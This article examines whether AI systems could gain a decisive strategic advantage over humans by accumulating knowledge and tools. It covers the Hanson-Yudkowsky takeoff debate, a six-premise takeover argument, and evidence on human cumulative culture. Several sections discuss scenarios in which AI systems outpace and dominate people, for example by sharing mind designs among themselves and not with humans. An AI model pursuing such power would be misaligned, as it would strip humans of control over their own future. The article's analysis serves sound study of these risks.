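# Whether AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans through accumulated tools and culture

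## What would a decisive advantage through tools and culture be?

Cumulative culture is the body of knowledge and techniques that people inherit, improve and pass on, until it contains things that no individual could have invented. Making a wristwatch, for example, depends on metallurgy, gear-cutting, arithmetic and an agreed division of the day, each of which took many people many generations to develop. Other animals learn too, and some copy one another, but little of what they learn builds up. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of debate with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that a cat learns a good deal over its life, but all of it is lost when the cat dies. People pass their skills on through language and writing.

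Many researchers credit this difference with much of humans' dominance over other species. The question is whether AI systems could accumulate their own knowledge and tools faster than people do, and whether that would give them power people could not resist.

Much of what humans have accumulated is stored outside anyone's head. An external tool is anything outside a mind that extends what the mind can do, including a page of writing or a database as well as a hammer. Someone with pencil and paper can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which they could hardly do in their head. An AI system can use a file of notes or a program it wrote last week in a similar way.

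Some tools help people make better tools. This could lead to recursive improvement, in which each gain in ability makes the next one easier to obtain. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of this idea. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

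Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces, which Good's argument leaves open. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this quantity *k*, a symbol borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces in a pile of uranium. If *k* is below one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process dies out. With *k* at one half, for example, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. If *k* is slightly above one, gains compound steadily, as they have in the world economy, and if it is well above one, there is an explosion.

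An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, is an example of self-improvement that stops. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code to make it a little faster, but a second pass brings no further improvement.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length, in a scheme quoted in Hanson's 2014 review on the blog Overcoming Bias. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. An AI system that matched a good engineer in January and outdid every engineering firm by December would have had a moderate takeoff. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. For comparison, Hanson estimated that the world economy then took fifteen years to double.

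A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition. The idea comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as one sufficient for complete domination of the world. Humans have something like it over gorillas, whose fate, as Bostrom points out, now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Examples between human groups are harder to find. A member of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another member doubted that this monopoly was decisive, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and might have survived the loss of a few cities. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic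 advantage* entry adds that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may also have to withstand later attacks.

### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting AI systems to gain such an advantage through tools and culture runs like this.

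1. Human power comes largely from accumulated knowledge and tools, and only partly from the cleverness of individual brains.
2. AI systems can accumulate knowledge and tools too.
3. They can do so faster than people.
4. What they gain helps them to gain more.
5. The resulting lead does not spread to people in time for them to catch up.
6. The lead is large enough to prevail over all human opposition.

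Premise 1 is meant to show that accumulation can confer power at all. Premise 4 is needed to get from a difference in speed to a widening gap. Without it, AI systems that learn ten times as fast as people would gain about ten times as much new knowledge, and that ratio would stay constant.

Premise 5 matters because the AI systems' lead depends on how long people take to learn what the systems know. Suppose the systems' stock of knowledge doubles every year, and people learn everything in it after a delay of six months. The AI lead then never exceeds a factor of about 1.4. If the delay is ten years, the lead grows to a factor of about a thousand. These figures are only illustrative, since knowledge is not a single quantity that doubles, but in any model like this the delay matters as much as the speed of growth.

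### The debate of 2008, and what the sceptics reject

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated most of these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly in November and December 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky cofounded, later published the exchange as a free book. "Foom" in its title is their word for a sudden takeoff. Haggstrom (2013) describes the core topic as the likelihood that an AI better than humans at building AIs would build a smarter one, which would do the same, and so on, until within weeks or even hours one of them could take over the world.

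Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It sells almost nothing, keeps the improvements for its own toolmakers, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make an investor believe this, then offered a real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers as tools for improving tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. In Hanson's view, Engelbart had the right ideas, but they were not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

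Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too little of the work needed to make further improvements. If a component accounts for 5 per cent of overall performance, making it 50 per cent better improves the whole by 2.5 per cent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the component accounts for half, the whole improves by 25 per cent. A mouse saves a writer time at the keyboard but doesn't change the part of the brain that thinks of the sentence. On this view, the same limit has applied throughout human history, because people used existing science to do more science while their brains stayed the same, and an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be free of that limit.

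Hanson disagreed, replying that economies are full of loops in which one kind of progress speeds up another, and that these usually add up to ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He also argued that the ability to rewrite oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it well.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI's gains would spread. Hanson noted that better brains could not spread from early humans to chimpanzees because species do not exchange genes. Among humans, however, innovations spread through imitation and talk, which has always limited how much their first holders could gain. He asked why an AI's discoveries would be different. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because the discoveries that mattered most would be better designs for minds. People cannot install an improved cortex, so they would be left out even if AI systems traded such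 designs among themselves.

Hanson's mailing-list message *Two draft papers* (2006) argued that an AI could take off in isolation only if it had an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally. A person already shares ideas within one head far more easily than with anyone else, yet most innovation comes from ideas that many people share, so a modest advantage would do little. In a 2014 review on Overcoming Bias, he made the point to Bostrom with an analogy. Someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry alone and waving it about in the town square. The review also supposed that software might need centuries to rival human abilities, a guess that is now out of date, but the argument about sharing does not depend on it. That argument applies mainly to a lone project, and is weaker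 for a large population of AI systems that share freely with one another and not with people.

Neither man convinced the other, and the evidence they had could hardly have settled the disagreement. They were reasoning from a few precedents (the first humans, farming, industry) and could not agree on which of them resembled AI. According to *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, the story Yudkowsky told in those years makes up roughly the first two thirds of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025.

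Hanson mainly rejects premise 5. He also doubts that the feedback in premise 4 is strong enough to put one project ahead of everyone else. Other sceptics reject different premises.

Some deny premise 4 altogether because they expect each further step in intelligence to be far harder than the one before, so that *k* stays below one. Others dispute premise 3 because they think knowledge comes mostly from observing the world, which faster thinking does not speed up much. A sceptical note on the economics site Econlib argues that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

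Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a more political objection to premise 6 in the discussion under KatjaGrace's post. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm would be to rob the world and get away with it. He allowed that the outcome could be different if a very fast change took most of the world by surprise.

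Few people reject premise 2 outright. The doubts about it are practical and concern whether existing AI agents (models that take a series of actions to complete a task) store what they learn in a form good enough for others to build on.

### How both sides use the premise about culture

Someone can reject premise 1 and still think AI could gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky sees the danger in a better brain. He gives the brain most of the credit for human success and regards writing and science as shallow additions to it. To illustrate this, he suggests trying to teach chimpanzees the experimental method. In the same debate, Hanson leaned towards culture as the explanation. He thought the key difference between humans and chimpanzees was the ability to save knowledge that used to be lost at death, and asked whether a future system could gain by saving something comparable that was still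 being lost.

Cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and customs change as people pass them on, became a serious part of the dispute after the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published *The Secret of Our Success* in 2015. Henrich argued that individual people are much less clever than they think, and that humans owe their success as a species to what they learn from one another. Readers interested in AI drew opposite conclusions from his argument.

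If a human brain achieves so little without the culture it inherits, then a machine as intelligent as a human, but with no culture behind it, would also achieve little, and far less than a civilisation. For this reason, Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's secret weapon*, thought AIs that rely on processing power alone were unlikely to outcompete people.

The argument for the alarming conclusion starts from the same premise. If fairly ordinary brains became so powerful by gaining access to a growing stock of knowledge, a machine with the same access should be far more powerful than its raw intelligence suggests. It could read in weeks what took people millennia to work out. It might even get more from that knowledge than people do. People follow many useful customs without knowing why they work, and a machine that could tell useful customs from useless ones could keep only the useful ones.

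Both inferences are reasonable and compatible, because one is about an AI with no culture and the other is about an AI that has ours or is building its own. Showing that culture matters is therefore not enough to establish whether AI would be weak or overwhelming. That depends on premises 2 and 3, which concern what AI systems can inherit and how quickly they add to it.

It can also be used to argue against the comparison with apes. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes much of the gap between people and chimpanzees to symbolic language, which lets people record knowledge and keep developing it. He calls this a step from zero to one, since chimpanzees have no such language. People have already taken that step, so an AI system that also takes it does not, by that step alone, gain the advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees.

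## How much of human capability comes from culture and tools?

Several kinds of evidence support premise 1, that human power comes largely from accumulated knowledge and tools. Psychologists have given small children and apes the same tests, and watched people improve a device one after another. Records describe expeditions that died where local people lived comfortably. Other studies measure what a single tool, such as a chart or a set of number words, lets its user do.

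### Children and apes on the same tests

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the great apes. The simplest explanation of human success is that the larger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking. A competing explanation, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that children have a special early talent for communicating with other people and learning from them, and that most of what distinguishes adult humans from great apes develops from what they learn this way.

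The two accounts lead to different predictions about children too young for school. If people are more intelligent in general, a small child should beat an ape by about the same margin at everything. If the cultural account is right, the child should be no better than an ape at dealing with objects but much better at dealing with people.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each worked through the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or pulling in a reward with a stick. The other six concerned other people, such as following someone's gaze. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

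| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and the children did far better on the social ones, as the cultural account predicts. The widest gap was in social learning, or learning from others by imitation, teaching or reading. Social learning was tested in only three trials, and in each one an adult first showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem. Without those trials, the children's average lead on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

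Children and chimpanzees had level scores for causality because their strengths on different tasks cancelled out. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick (74 per cent succeeded, against 23 per cent of the children). The children were better at the three tasks that required a judgement about causes before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

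The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children had already been talking for about a year. The results show that people have no great advantage in physical reasoning at an age when most of their education is still to come. They do not show where the later advantage comes from, because between the ages of two and twenty people's brains mature while they are also being educated.

The apes may have been at a disadvantage on the social tasks because humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting, and that earlier studies with the same tasks found no sign that having a human partner mattered. They also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs have no cumulative culture, so skill at reading people is evidently not enough to produce it.

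### Copying a method and building on it

Children also copy differently from apes. Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993), in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rake-like tool and put something desirable out of reach. Some watched a person use the tool one way, and others watched a person use it another way. The children used the method they had seen, while the chimpanzees behaved the same way whichever method they had seen. The chimpanzees still did better than those who saw no demonstration, so they had apparently learned that the tool could bring the object closer but ignored how the person did it. Call and Tomasello, in *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)*, got the same result with sixteen orangutans.

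In one method, the demonstrator held the rake with its teeth down, which worked poorly because sweets slipped through the gaps. In *The Earthling's secret weapon*, Levy says that the chimpanzees flipped the rake over and used it efficiently while children kept copying the bad method, and concludes that the chimpanzees acted more intelligently. That conclusion goes too far, because chimpanzees who behave the same way after either demonstration are ignoring the method rather than recognizing a bad one.

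The habit that leads people to copy bad methods also preserves good ones whose purpose is not obvious. It raises transmission fidelity, the chance that a skill or idea is passed on intact. *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2013), a review of the field, credits the psychologist Michael Tomasello with comparing the process to a ratchet. Faithful copying keeps an improvement from being lost, so someone has the chance to add the next one.

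In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested whether groups of animals could do this. They built a three-stage puzzle box and gave it to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchins, which are South American monkeys known for using tools. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The chimpanzees and capuchins received carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children received larger, more attractive stickers at each stage.

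After 30 hours with the box, one chimpanzee out of 33 had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. Adding chimpanzees already trained to open all three stages made little difference. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached it within two and a half hours.

The children treated the box as a joint project. Dean and colleagues counted 23 times when one child taught another, always in words ("push that button there"), and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker it had won. They saw no teaching or gifts of food among the chimpanzees or capuchins. Every child who reached the third stage had copied others, been taught, or received gifts, and most had benefited from at least two of these. The researchers found little support for other explanations of the animals' failure, including theft of rewards, dominant animals monopolizing the box,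 group members ignoring low-ranking inventors, and animals being content with the first reward.

They concluded that the children succeeded because of teaching, imitation and generosity. But they had not tested whether a child could open the box alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine reached the third stage without help, compared with 15 in the original groups, but in samples this small the difference could be chance. Being in a group made a clearer difference at the first door, which 27 of the children in groups got past, compared with 16 of those on their own.

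Reindl and colleagues distinguish two meanings of cumulative culture. Some researchers use the term for any process in which a technique improves as it passes from one individual to another. Others reserve it for results that no individual could have reached alone. The puzzle box is a fair test only under the first definition, since a quarter of the children could complete the whole task by themselves, but the second definition is the one that matters for premise 1.

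The later result also complicates the comparison with apes. Nine of 35 children did alone in 20 minutes what one of 33 chimpanzees did in a group in 30 hours. Something other than teaching and imitation during the experiment must account for much of that gap. Children could have better brains for mechanical puzzles, although the 2007 tests found little sign of this at a younger age. Experience could also explain the gap, since a four-year-old in Britain has handled many buttons, dials and sliding doors, and that experience is a product of culture.

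### What happened to explorers without local knowledge

Adults without access to the right culture provide another kind of evidence. In 1846 ice trapped two British ships under Sir John Franklin near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. The expedition was well equipped and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic journey, but everyone on it died. The Netsilik Inuit regarded the same island as rich in resources. Levy relates that the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there half a century later, and that Netsilik people taught him many of the skills he needed.

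Living as the Inuit did took a great deal of learning. To make a parka, someone had to hunt caribou, stretch the skins, scrape them, moisten them, stretch them again, and then sew them into a garment that held in heat and let moisture out. People wore three layers of stockings, each of a different design, under two kinds of boot. The central Inuit built snow houses that stayed above 10 degrees Celsius inside when it was below minus 25 outside, without the walls melting.

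Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north and died on the way back in 1861. Aboriginal people had given their party cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves and mixed it with water, as they had seen others do, but they did not roast it first. Unroasted nardoo depletes the body's vitamin B1, so although it filled their stomachs, it probably hastened their deaths. A third member of the party, John King, lived with the Yandruwandha people until a rescue party found him.

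Harvard Magazine reports that Henrich uses cases like these to argue that human brains grew because people needed to acquire and store cultural knowledge. The cases do show that capable adults with every reason to try could not reinvent local knowledge in the time they had. Amundsen's case also shows that an outsider could learn much of that knowledge from local people.

The stories of explorers who died, such as Franklin's men and Burke and Wills, are weaker evidence about how much brains matter. Franklin's men had plenty of culture, including navigation, metalworking and tinned food, so comparing them with the Netsilik shows little about what a mind could do without any culture. An expedition of more than a hundred men also needed far more food than a small hunting camp, and might have starved even with Netsilik skills. Burke and Wills failed in a different way, by distrusting the people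 who could have helped them. Moreover, writers retell these stories because the explorers died, and expeditions that improvised successfully make less striking examples.

The cases also don't show how the Netsilik developed their knowledge. Each improvement to a parka or a snow house may have come from an accident that someone recognized as useful, or from someone thinking hard about heat and moisture. A Netsilik teacher could not have taught these skills to a chimpanzee, so even if inventing them all takes many lifetimes, learning them clearly takes an unusual brain.

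### The case for reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes human success mainly to reasoning. Most animals adapt to new dangers or prey by evolving, which takes many generations. People can think up a trap, a poison or an ambush within a day, and their prey cannot evolve a defence that fast. Pinker argues that humans therefore occupy a "cognitive niche", a way of living that depends on working out causes and effects. In his account, reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, because a good idea is worth more to someone who can trade it.

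Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, agree that nobody is clever enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in any given habitat, but they think everybody is clever enough to acquire each piece of it. For tools, they attribute this ability to technical reasoning, which is reasoning about the physical properties of objects. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife has learned that a thin, hard, sharp thing cuts through a softer, thicker one, and can use the same principle to choose a saw for a plank. A person who reasons like this can see what matters in a demonstration and how to improve on it. Osiurak and Reynaud therefore reject the usual division between imitation as a social skill and invention as a private one. They think technical reasoning underlies both, and that teaching and imitation speed up a process that they do not start.

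Part of their evidence comes from patients with brain damage. They locate technical reasoning in the left inferior parietal lobe, towards the back and side of the brain. Patients with semantic dementia, which damages the temporal lobes, lose much of their knowledge of what familiar tools are for, but many can still use tools fairly well if the parietal area is intact. This suggests that people have a distinct ability to handle mechanical problems, but it does not show that the ability came before culture in human evolution, or that it is enough to start cultural accumulation.

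The best-known experiment against this view is a 2019 study by Maxime Derex and colleagues, described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. French university students, arranged in 14 chains of five, moved the weights on a wheel's four spokes to make the wheel reach the bottom of a one-metre sloping track sooner. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain.

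The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour among the first students in each chain to 145.7 among the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154, so the chains achieved more than two thirds of the available improvement. After finishing, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The students' understanding did not improve along with the wheels. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, while guessing would give 3.3.

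In a second set of 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but this made no clear difference to the wheel's speed. That speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and whether the wheel's centre of mass starts in a position that gives it a push. Most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

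Critics have questioned both the test and the conclusion. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak explains that the test offered "no difference" as an answer for every pair of wheels, although it was never correct. A student who assumed the three answers were equally common would have lost about a third of the marks. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never handled the device. In this experiment, participants' understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

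The flaw in the first test would have lowered everyone's score and made a small gain in understanding harder to detect, but it could hardly have hidden a large one. The wording of the answers therefore may not explain the whole disagreement. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later version of the test, describes the two earlier outcomes as fundamentally different.

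The researchers' positions are closer together than that. Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as none, and noted that the students had avoided settings that would obviously slow the wheel. Derex's team also noticed that students concentrated on the more promising settings, and accepted that this sped up the improvement. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, suggest why partial understanding might be enough. People who see a device may reconstruct it based on how they think it works, instead of copying it blindly, and so gradually move towards similar good designs.

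Robert Boyd, a co-author of the wheel study, still thinks culture matters more than individual reasoning. He cites an earlier computer experiment in which people built tools that made other tools. People with access to others' solutions did better than those working alone, and their advantage grew as the task became more complicated. One clever person can work out a wheel with two relevant variables, but a bow is much harder because the wood, length, cross-section, string and arrow all affect one another.

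No single percentage can express how much of human capability is cultural, because neither the brain nor inherited knowledge achieves much without the other. The experiments support the narrower claims that people with the same brains can do vastly different things depending on the knowledge they inherit, and that people can improve a device without anyone fully understanding it.

### What external tools add

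Much of that inheritance takes the form of external tools, and how they help is not always obvious. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship tracked its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and reported the bearings by telephone to the bridge. There, one person wrote them down and another drew each bearing as a line on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The crew repeated this process every few minutes.

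Finding a ship's position from bearings is a trigonometry problem, but the crew on the bridge solved it without doing any trigonometry. With the chart and plotting instruments, they only had to read numbers, draw lines and see where the lines met. Hutchins's even simpler example is the navigators' rule for speed. A ship's speed in knots is the number of yards it covers in three minutes divided by 100, because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in that time is making 15 knots. The navigator only has to drop two zeros, because someone long ago noticed how the units fit together. On Hutchins's account, the tools replace a hard task with several easy ones without making any sailor better at mathematics, and the crew as a whole can do what none of its members could do unaided.

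In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address is among his beliefs even before he looks it up. Critics reply that a thing can help a mind work without being part of it, as spectacles help an eye. This dispute matters little for measuring human capability, because Otto needs the notebook to get to the museum whether or not it is part of his mind.

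Some tools, such as number words, are learned from other people and then used in thought. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã adults a row of objects and asked them to lay out the same number. They did this almost perfectly when they could pair the objects off one by one. When the researchers hid the row first, the participants made mistakes, and the mistakes grew with the number of objects. The Pirahã evidently understand that two groups can match exactly, but they lack a way to carry an exact number in memory, which a word like "seven" provides.

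The mental abacus is a more elaborate example. Children first learn to calculate on a real abacus, then practise moving the beads of an imagined one. Experts can add long columns of figures very quickly this way. David Barner and colleagues, in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016), followed 204 Indian schoolchildren for three years, some of them randomly assigned to abacus training. The trained children became better at arithmetic than the others, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not improve, so the gain came from the technique and not from greater general ability. The training helped children who already had good spatial memory the most, so the benefit of the tool again depended on the brain using it.

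External tools do at least three jobs. Some store knowledge, as a nautical chart records depths and coastlines for people who never met the surveyors. Some compute the information a user needs from other information, as plotting instruments turn two bearings into a position. Others, such as a ship's engine and rudder, act on the world. Similarly, an AI agent can store knowledge in notes, compute with programs and act on the world with robot arms.

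The difference between knowledge and physical tools matters for power because knowledge is much easier to copy. Once someone has drawn a chart or written a program, making a second copy takes almost no material or labour, while a second ship takes nearly as much steel and labour as the first. Knowledge can therefore build up much faster than the means of using it. For example, Franklin's men would have needed caribou skins as well as a pattern to make parkas.

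### Culture in other animals

If cumulative culture explains human dominance, it should be absent or much weaker in other animals. Many animals have traditions. Dean and colleagues' 2013 review cites field studies that identified 39 customs among chimpanzees, such as cracking nuts and clasping hands while grooming, and 24 among orangutans. But a group can have many traditions without improving any of them, and the review describes the reported cases of improvement as disputed. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, however, the primatologist Victoria Horner argued that chimpanzees have the right elements for cumulative culture, including imitation, and that it might be extremely rare in other species rather than wholly absent.

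An experiment published in 2024 made the boundary between human and animal culture harder to draw. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, by Alice Bridges and colleagues, describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers could train bees to open it only by adding a temporary reward for the first step, because no bee would persist with an unrewarded action. When untrained bees then spent time with trained ones, a third of them learned the whole sequence without ever being rewarded for the first step.

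*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* describes an experiment that Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

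Both results are evidence against the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could not discover for themselves. They fall short of full cumulative culture, because human trainers supplied the difficult step. The bees and chimpanzees demonstrated the copying half of Tomasello's ratchet, but none improved on what it had learned and passed on a better version.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman think researchers have misidentified what makes human culture distinctive. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), they compared human culture with animal traditions and with other non-genetic ways that parents pass traits to offspring. They concluded that neither gradual accumulation nor faithful transmission is unique to people. For instance, a young leafcutter ant queen carries a piece of her colony's fungus when she leaves to start a new colony,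 so her descendants inherit a crop that ants have cultivated for millions of years.

According to Morgan and Feldman, these other systems run out of possibilities. A whale's song can become more elaborate without leading to anything other than song, while human culture can keep producing new kinds of things. A technique from one field can also become a component in another, as when glassmaking led to lenses, and lenses to microscopes and the study of germs. They suggest this is because people can hold long sequences of steps in mind, with goals nested inside other goals, which lets them plan, teach and modify procedures of almost any length. If they are right, premise 1 depends on a mental ability as well as on inherited knowledge, and an animal or machine could accumulate a great deal within a narrow range without gaining anything like human power.

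## What makes knowledge accumulate over generations?

An improvement adds to a group's knowledge only if it survives until somebody improves on it. How long it survives depends on how accurately people copy it, how many people try, and who learns from whom.

### Accurate copying

Suppose one person teaches a skill to one successor, who teaches the next, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The average number of people who hold the skill is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.90, the skill passes through ten people on average before it disappears. At 0.95 it passes through twenty, and at 0.99 through a hundred. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the average time in which someone might find an improvement.

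Longer procedures are harder to pass on without error. If a skill has twenty steps and a learner has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the learner gets the whole skill right only 82 per cent of the time. When each learner teaches the next, the first error comes, on average, at the fifth or sixth person.

Dean and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical analysis by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, who concluded that cumulative culture cannot emerge without accurate transmission, however fast individuals innovate. According to another model from the same year, more opportunities for social learning might be enough for it to emerge. These findings may be compatible, because repeated chances to learn raise the odds of success. A learner with a 50 per cent chance at each of four independent attempts has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

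People have also found ways to make copying easier. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, teaching, simpler steps, and general principles that help a learner work out the details. Sometimes the knowledge itself becomes easier to copy. In an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues, which Dean and colleagues describe, participants learned invented words for moving coloured shapes, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. As mistakes accumulated, the vocabulary became smaller and less varied but more regular, with similar words for similar colours and movements. In some chains, copying errors eventually fell to zero.

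### Why the number of learners matters

In a real group, a learner can choose among many teachers. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) calculates how much that choice helps.

Henrich's model has *N* learners with different levels of some skill, such as making straight arrow shafts. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, and the most common result is α below the expert's level. Results vary, with β setting the spread, so a few learners do better than the expert through luck or experiment. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

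With this curve, the best of *N* people is above the group's average by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy is below the best person by α − 0.577β, which is a little less than α because the lucky few pull the average up. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the first quantity minus the second:

change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. The result is zero when the number of learners is exp(α/β − 0.577). Raising α from seven to eight times β, a modest increase in difficulty, nearly triples the number of learners a group needs to avoid losing the skill, from about 616 to about 1,674.

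The table applies the formula to an easier skill and a harder one, with β set to 1. The figures are changes in average skill per generation.

| | 4,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (α = 7) | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| Harder skill (α = 8) | +0.87 | −0.52 |

When the group shrinks, progress on the easier skill slows, while the harder skill starts to decay. A talented individual may still reinvent a better technique now and then, but the next generation's copies are mostly worse and the gain disappears.

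Variation in the results, β, helps the group, because if all learners make the same mistakes, nobody has a chance to stumble on something better. This matters for identical copies of an AI model. Each added learner also helps less as the group grows. Doubling the group adds 0.69β per generation whether it grows from 500 to 1,000 or from five million to ten million.

The result does not depend on the Gumbel curve. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the philosopher Krist Vaesen replaced it with an ordinary bell curve and got the same pattern, though with a somewhat lower risk of loss. Other assumptions affect the result more.

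### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. The rising sea cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, eventually leaving about 200 kilometres of water separating it from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

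Some of the difference came from losses. At a site called Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and soon afterwards the bone tools disappeared. At about the same time, fish bones vanished from sites across the island, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish. One researcher has argued that the earlier fish bones came from the guts of seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished. Meanwhile, their stone tools became smaller and finer.

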